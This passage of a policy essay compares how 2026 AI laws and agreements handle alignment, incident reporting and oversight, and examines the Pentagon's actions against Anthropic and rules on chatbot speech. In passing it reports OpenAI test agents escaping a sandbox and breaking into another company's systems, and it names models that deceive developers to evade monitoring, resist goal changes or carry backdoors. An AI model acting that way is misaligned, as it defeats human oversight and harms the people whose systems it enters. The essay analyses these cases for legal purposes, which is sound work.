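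The definition requires no minimum number of deaths and is far broader than California's. An AI companion that made millions of teenagers lonelier would not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could plausibly argue that it created a systemic one. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities in question. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

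Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, but it does not specify whose intent counts. More detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't must show compliance another way.

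The code's chapter on safety names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It treats misalignment as a possible source of these risks, particularly loss of control, rather than as a separate category. It asks signatories to consider misalignment along with tendencies such as deceiving people or resisting changes to a model's goals. One such tendency is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for duties that the law would impose on a person in the same position. Avoiding lawlessness is close to what Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment.

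A signatory therefore has to look for misalignment and explain how much it adds to a risk, but nobody has to certify that the model is aligned. This matches what audits can do, since they can find hidden tendencies but cannot rule them out. Signatories set their own risk tiers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Office may disagree.

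The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company after hearing its side, and the company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas California's attorney general has to win in court before a company pays anything. Combined with a target as loose as "society as a whole", the Commission's power comes closer than anything else in these laws to the discretion that critics fear. Harmful manipulation is the part most open to misuse, since it resembles the "mass persuasion risk" on Patel's list. The code limits it to strategic distortion of people's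 beliefs or behaviour through methods such as deception and personalised targeting, which would be hard to apply to one unwelcome answer about tariffs. But the Commission has used these powers for only a few months, so there is no record yet to show how it will interpret the terms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump wants the government to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

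1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
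4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls and receives reports from both sets of auditors.

The accord includes a commitment to monitor alignment but doesn't define the word, so each company can choose the meaning that suits it. The other three commitments are easier to check, because a company either has an external auditor and a board committee or it doesn't. But they also depend on how alignment is defined, because the auditor needs to know what the controls should achieve.

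The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord acknowledges that making the measures law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding. The Cato Institute praised much of its design, especially that companies can choose an auditor the government has not licensed. It also pointed out that developers that never signed have made no commitments, and that smaller companies had no say in commitments that courts might one day treat as the standard for the whole industry.

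A company's public promise can become enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under the agency's general test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor reviews its controls every year, and no such review had ever taken place, the FTC could compare the statement with the facts without deciding whether the model is aligned.

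Vaguer promises are a much weaker basis for an FTC case. A company that claims to have "robust" controls can defend almost any controls as robust, and courts often treat such language as a boast that no reasonable customer relies on. Signing a document with the president also may not count as making a claim to consumers. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had repeated the commitments in its own advertising or safety reports.

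Cato thinks this kind of enforcement makes the accord somewhat enforceable, but asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. In an ordinary deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order against repeating the deception, and a company that breaks the order risks fines. Those limits are fairly clear, but the accord does not restrict export controls, and the limits would mean little if the government used export controls instead of bringing a case.

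### Federal rules still in preparation

The White House assigned the accord's implementation to a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). By mid-October the force had begun work with a 120-day deadline and had told AI companies to report "incidents", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The instruction included a warning that failure to take responsibility would not be tolerated. Because the force can influence contracts and export controls, companies have good reason to comply even if no statute requires it.

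On 4 November Emil Michael, the force's vice chair, promised to set out all the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such an account could reduce uncertainty, for example by explaining when an AI agent that breaks into a computer system violates computer crime law, but it could not create new legal duties, and courts would not have to accept the government's interpretation of existing ones.

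On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance measures. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges. Central coordination should help prosecutors interpret vague terms more consistently, but it would also make it easier for political appointees to influence individual cases.

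Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the next House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable for an AI bill. However, Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if Democrats hold exactly 250 seats, 40 in the House.

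Wiblin expects measures that both parties already support to have the best chance of adoption. Export controls on China and stronger protection for model weights come first, and there are signs of support for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches". Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills. Apart from kill switches, the domestic measures mostly concern facts that an inspector could establish. A kill switch would raise the harder question of who may use it and on what grounds.

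The most developed House proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's Frontier Act, also changed after the election. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version she released in November would set a federal minimum for AI laws. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that train more capable successors. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. In the same week as Trahan's release, Californian lawmakers proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. An emergency shutdown would require somebody to decide when a model had become too dangerous to leave running, a judgement that SB 53 avoided.

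### One attack under several laws

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that the law did not cover the break-in because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents. The wording of the statute points to a different obstacle. California's reporting form asks whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so events before release can count. But developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", which must fit one of four descriptions:

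- *Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.* The agents attacked another company's systems and injured nobody.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.* An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but the definition also refers to more than 50 casualties or more than $1bn in damage.
- *Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.* OpenAI lost control of the agents, but again nobody was hurt.
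- *A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last description comes closest. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks, not whether they would deceive the company. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to escape the sandbox, rather than exploiting a technical weakness. It would also be hard to show that the agents subverted monitoring, since nobody was monitoring them.

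Most of the gap therefore comes from requiring an injury or an enormous loss before a developer must report. Lehane's proposal avoids this gap by covering the break-in itself. New York's law has the same gap because it defines an incident the same way, and its shorter deadline of 72 hours applies only to events that meet that definition.

Another requirement in SB 53 might still have applied to OpenAI. Large developers must describe how they manage risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and must follow their own descriptions. If OpenAI's framework had promised to isolate and monitor its test agents, the attorney general could have sued the company for breaking that promise. A promise only to take appropriate precautions would have left the attorney general much less to enforce.

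OpenAI's duties under EU rules depend largely on which model the agents were using. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the company had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, disrupted infrastructure and serious harm to property, so a break-in at a software company does not clearly qualify. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack.

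If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could have claimed the exemption for testing. The Commission could have answered that agents operating in another company's live systems were no longer in laboratory testing, but no court has settled the question. Either way, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to do so began in August.

The White House accord matches the attack most closely, because its first commitment is that models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. But the accord came two months too late to apply to the attack, and a company that broke it would be penalized only if the FTC could show that the company had misled its customers.

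| Law or agreement | Target | Evidence of compliance | Terms left open | Who interprets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Following a published safety framework, reporting incidents, making truthful statements | The framework, reports on each model, confidential summaries | "Material" risk, "control", "deceptive techniques" | The developer first, then the attorney general and a court |
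| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, plus registration | The same, in more detail, plus a disclosure statement | The same, plus what the new office may ask for | The office through its regulations, the attorney general and a court |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same, plus a yearly audit | The auditor's report | "Substantially complied", "generally accepted auditing standards" | The auditor first, then the attorney general and a court |
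| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028–29) | The competence and independence of auditors | An application or registration, and later reports | "Integrity", "objectivity", sufficient expertise | A state agency |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Model reports, outside evaluations, incident reports | Harm to "society as a whole", acceptable risk, "harmful manipulation" | The Commission, subject to appeal to the Court of Justice |
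| White House accord | Internal controls, with internal, external and board oversight | An external auditor's assessment | "Alignment", "robust", "unintended" access | The companies and their auditors; the FTC if a public promise proves deceptive |

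## Whether security powers have been used politically against AI companies

The two strongest American actions against an AI company in 2026 were both against Anthropic, and officials used powers over military purchasing and exports rather than any AI law. Officials can almost always give a security reason for using such powers, so the stated reason is weak evidence of their motive. Better evidence is whether the action went further than the danger required, and whether officials behaved as though they believed in the danger.

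### From contract dispute to security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200m. That autumn the Pentagon asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

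On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

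Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page memo on the risk the following Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
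| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulating" an information technology product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful: district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one: federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |

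Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that a globalised electronics industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions two years later described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company the government had publicly designated under such laws, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

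### The evidence of retaliation

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had complained of its "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Neither remark described a way to sabotage a computer system. Michael's memo was supposed to be a risk assessment, but it gave Anthropic's increasingly hostile tone in the press as one reason the risk had grown.

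Officials also behaved as though they did not expect sabotage. At one meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with unusual cyber abilities.

Michael's main technical claim in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model stays the same until the Pentagon tests and installs a replacement. The government did not contest this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that the same was true of many companies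 that supply the military with software.

The government had also skipped steps. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters did not discuss any milder measures, although the 2010 law required him to tell Congress which ones he had considered and why they would not work.

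The orders reached well beyond military systems. The agency that oversees housing finance announced that it was dropping Anthropic's products. The orders would also have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but they would not agree to an injunction against it.

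Lin rejected some of Anthropic's arguments. She found the company had not shown that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and on one claim she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

### The contractor's veto

The government has a better defence than the one in Michael's memo, and it does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Armed forces cannot plan an operation if a supplier may refuse to let its product be used. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's argument that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk whatever its intentions. Ben Thompson makes a democratic version of this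 case, arguing that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

Michael applied the argument to suppliers on CNBC in November. He said the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain make weapons, so a product they cannot use for weapons is a risk to it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

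Thompson's principle easily justifies a decision not to buy Claude. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon might make that choice and had offered to help it switch suppliers. The principle can also justify some control over subcontractors. If a missile manufacturer built Claude into a guidance system, the Pentagon would be subject to Anthropic's limits without having agreed to them. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with this. However, the rule she gave as an example applies to firms the government has already suspended or barred, and it exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. So the Pentagon had a real problem, but it was far too small to explain the boycott.

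The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered only the designation under the 2018 law. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that it mattered whether Anthropic could alter the model already in use, because everyone knew that the Pentagon would need a different one within months. In September he wrote the majority opinion upholding the designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing things that government users asked for.

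The evidence about those refusals is weaker than it sounds. Government lawyers in California repeatedly cited an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there was dissatisfied with the result. But Katsas's reasoning required only a reasonable fear about future models, which a developer can train to refuse other tasks.

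His reading of the statute matters more for AI law than his view of the facts. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" its design and that the government need not show a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

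Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On this reading, ordinary alignment work could make a developer a supply chain risk whenever a model's refusal interferes with something the Pentagon considers necessary. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, and warned that contractors would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives the example of a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection.

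### Two courts and one motive

The two laws are worded differently, which may be enough to explain why the courts read them differently. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since the same First Amendment applies in both. Lin found that officials had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the majority in Washington found that they had acted because the company refused a contract term.

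These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges reviewed different actions. Lin considered Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's boycott as well as the designation under the 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from defence work. A government could exclude a supplier over a contract term and also denounce and boycott it to punish it. The evidence of a political motive is strong for the order and the boycott, but weaker for the exclusion from military systems.

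It is hard to be more certain because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government at the same time. If another company had done only one of these, its treatment could help show which one officials were reacting to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so there is no such company to compare it with.

Lin did have two partial answers. First, the same limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic its security clearances. Second, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might have secretly altered its model even after agreeing to every term. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and Anthropic's refusal to sign does not explain the designation very well.

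The judges did not split strictly by the party of the president who nominated them. Trump nominated Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, and Joe Biden nominated Lin. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the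 case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may use it.

The dispute did not cripple Anthropic, which went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2tn. But Lin had suspended most of the measures within weeks, so we can infer little from this about the harm they would have done if they had stayed in force. Anthropic estimated that it would have lost billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment. A small developer might not have had the money to fight two lawsuits at once.

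### The Fable 5 letter

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were pending, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reported concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic restored access about 18 days later.

The department was using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It can impose them on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the ordinary court review of agency action, which Anthropic had partly relied on in California. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution.

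There is a good case that the restriction was a real safety measure. A jailbreak is the kind of defect that defenders of narrow standards want regulators to look for, because a second tester can try to reproduce it and the result doesn't depend on the model's opinions. If the model could help with serious cyberattacks, the government had reason to act within days and to keep the details from attackers. The restriction also ended within three weeks, which looks more like a response to a fault than a campaign against a company.

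One reason to suspect a political motive is that the government was in court at the time, defending its treatment of Anthropic. It had also published no criteria for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to come off the market. Researchers have found jailbreaks for nearly every major chatbot, so without a published threshold an official could find grounds for acting against almost any developer. The quick restoration does not settle the matter, since Anthropic may have fixed the fault or officials may have made their point.

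The report of the jailbreak, a list of what changed before the models returned, and the results of the same test on rival models could help show whether the motive was political. Without these records, the episode is much better evidence of an arbitrary procedure than of a political motive. Whatever the motive, the missing criteria are a fault, because a developer acting in good faith could not have known in advance what would trigger a letter.

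Courts can do little about a restriction this short. In the supply chain dispute, Judge Lin moved quickly, issuing her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. Even if a company challenged an export letter the day it arrived, a ruling at that speed would take about as long as Anthropic waited for its models to return.

### Unpublished tests and "cooperation"

In September 2026 CBS News reported that the federal government had still not published its framework for testing AI models. The government has a reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. But it could still publish what the tests cover, the pass mark and the procedure for appeals, as examination boards do. Developers need this information, and publishing it would not help anyone cheat.

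Michael's remark, reported by Cato, about using export controls against companies that do not "cooperate" is more troubling in this setting because no published framework defines cooperation. It could mean handing over a model for testing or reporting a break-in. A law could require either, and a company could show that it had complied. But it could also mean accepting the government's contract terms, or not criticising the government in the press. Companies have to guess which of these Michael meant.

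He was also closely involved in the earlier dispute. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, he posted that "the hammer of justice" had smashed the company's arguments. The most charitable interpretation is that he has to protect the country from dangerous models, wants developers to take his calls, and was warning them plainly.

A remark is much weaker evidence than an order, but a successful threat produces no order because the company complies before officials have to act. The list of applicable federal laws that Michael promised in November would reduce the uncertainty only if it explained when the government may restrict a model and what a company must do to have the restriction lifted.

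### What the cases imply for an AI statute

Officials did all this without a law on AI alignment. Patel's side infers that people who stretched a purchasing law this far would do worse with a law about the values of AI systems. Supporters of a statute infer that officials improvised because no AI law specified when they could and could not act.

The supply chain litigation is a rough test of how much statutory wording matters, since the same officials used two laws against the same company on the same day. The designation that depended on the word "adversary" failed in court, while the one that depended on the looser word "manipulate" survived. Different judges decided the cases, so the wording may not fully explain the outcomes, but the majority in Washington did point to that difference. "Aligned with human welfare" is at least as loose as "manipulate", so the result supports concerns about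 a vague alignment statute.

These cases also give some support to people who want a precise legal standard. The 2010 law required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain himself to Congress, so Lin could point to specific duties he had neglected. The Fable 5 letter gave outsiders nothing similar to examine. However, such duties work only if judges enforce them. The 2018 law also contains rights to notice and a response, but the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's shortcomings as harmless, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

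The best evidence would come from what officials do after Congress passes an AI law. If they kept sending export letters and making designations, and also brought political cases under the new law, opponents would have been right that the law gave officials another power to use politically. Supporters would have been right if officials stopped using the older powers and based their actions under the new law on published test results. This comparison would be possible only if the government kept a record of every restriction and threat, including those it withdrew.

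Researchers would also need to know which companies the government left alone. Suppose that five developers have models with the same flaw, and that officials choose one of the five at random. There is a one in five chance that they will pick the company that is suing them, so a single case proves almost nothing. If they picked that company in three separate episodes, each with five equally flawed models, the chance of a coincidence would be

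1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125.

The events of 2026 do not count as three such episodes. They are not independent, because they all arose from one dispute, and nobody has published results for the other companies' models.

California could provide a comparison, because its attorney general is an elected Democrat and enforces a law with much narrower terms. If the state sued only companies whose owners supported Republicans and ignored similar violations by others, that would show that even a narrow law can be used politically. Fair enforcement over several years would suggest that narrow terms help prevent political use.

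For now, almost all the American evidence comes from one administration's treatment of one company, and Michael was involved in much of it. The 2010 law had existed for just over 15 years, under three presidents, before anyone publicly used it against an American company. So a loosely worded law does not lead to abuse by itself, but it can go unused for years until an official wants to use it. One such official in 15 years is far too little evidence to estimate *a*, the amount by which a new rule would raise the probability of serious abuse. The public record is probably also biased, because it includes a company that had the money and determination to sue but not any that quietly did what officials asked.

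## Whether rules on what models say are political control

None of the powers that American officials used against Anthropic refers to a model's opinions. Chinese rules regulate those opinions directly, and since 2025 American officials have tried to influence them too, as buyers of AI and as enforcers of consumer protection law. Safety and politics are hardest to separate in rules on what models say, because a false or bigoted answer can be a real defect, but people also call answers false or bigoted because they dislike them.

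### Socialist values as a test score

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, and also covers privacy, copyright and discrimination. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the state. Officials can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation.

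A developer could not tell from Article 4 alone whether its chatbot would pass. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, published a more detailed technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard, which divides unsafe content into 31 risks.

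| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, spreading "false and harmful information" | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
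| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | 20 |

The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 at random and read the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% must also pass a second check that uses keywords or software classifiers.

Two further sets of at least 500 questions test when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first set and at most 5% of those sampled from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, national image and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in a way the assessors accept.

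The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of the content from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not train on that source. Assessors then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96% must be acceptable.

A model could reach the pass mark despite failing many questions about socialist values. Only 400 of the 2,000 questions need to cover those values. If a developer included no more than that, a model could fail half of them, pass everything else and still score about 90%, although the refusal tests might expose it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

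Still, this standard has much of what defenders of narrow rules ask for. It is public, it sets sample sizes and pass marks, and a second assessor could repeat the test. Those features help developers know what the state expects and make it harder for an official to fail one company for an answer he accepts from another. They don't help a user who wants an honest account of Chinese history. Precision can keep officials to a rule's purpose, but part of this standard's purpose is to steer opinion.

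The numbers also depend on loose categories. The standard does not define "harming the national image", and developers have to write their own procedures for recognising it. Two assessors might still agree on nearly every answer because both know what the government objects to. Agreement between assessors would count as evidence against the claim that "aligned" is too vague, but it can come from censorship as well as from a clear definition.

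A democratic regulator could adopt the method but leave out the first group of risks. The standard also requires developers to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it for the public. Neither requirement affects what a chatbot can say about the government.

### What Washington will buy

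In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The text of the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) is more restrained. It covers only language models that federal agencies buy and states that the government "should be hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market.

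Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

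Some of the order's examples are plain errors. In one, from early 2024, Google's Gemini changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Google apologised and suspended the feature. Democrats and Republicans could both confirm this kind of mistake by checking a portrait.

But the order's description of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers use evidence to argue about how far systemic racism explains outcomes such as a gap in mortgage approvals. An official who treats the concept itself as a distortion has taken a side in that argument. The order names no right-wing dogma, and Republicans would have called it political if a Democratic president had banned "dogmas such as nationalism" in the same words.

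In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For some uses they may also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of any bias tests. They may ask what the vendor changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include the European Union and American states.

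The guidance sets no pass mark. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the system. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. This leniency makes the guidance a poor tool for improving models but also limits political pressure on vendors, who can mostly submit documents they already have. However, an official who wanted to reject a particular vendor could demand much more, and the vendor would have no published score to cite in its defence.

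Supporters can answer that the government, like any customer, can choose what to buy. A chatbot on a tax office's website gives answers on the government's behalf, and taxpayers can reasonably expect those answers to be free of political campaigning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against answers that put ideology before accuracy.

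Earlier equity rules were political too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed agencies to advance equity and civil rights, and his White House's Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety failure. These policies mainly concerned what software does to people, such as whether it denies them a job or a benefit, while Trump's order concerns what a model says. The two overlap, because training a general model to discriminate less can change its answers about race and sex. A vendor that added such training to please the government in 2023 might have had to defend it as non-ideological two years later.

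The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and degrade the information available online. Whether it does depends on how vendors comply. A vendor can add standing instructions to the version it gives federal agencies without changing the public version. Retraining a model is more expensive, so a vendor that retrained one for the government would probably sell the result to everybody. The order is easiest to defend as an ordinary purchasing decision when a vendor can satisfy it by changing only the standing instructions.

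### Ideology as deception

Consumer protection law applies to the versions of chatbots that everyone uses. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under state law and demanded internal records about how the companies designed and trained their chatbots.

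There is no correct answer to check the chatbot's ranking against. A company might defend the ranking in court, but it has to spend money responding to the demand for records long before a judge sees the case. The cheapest option is to train the model to decline such questions, so an official can influence its answers without having to prove anything.

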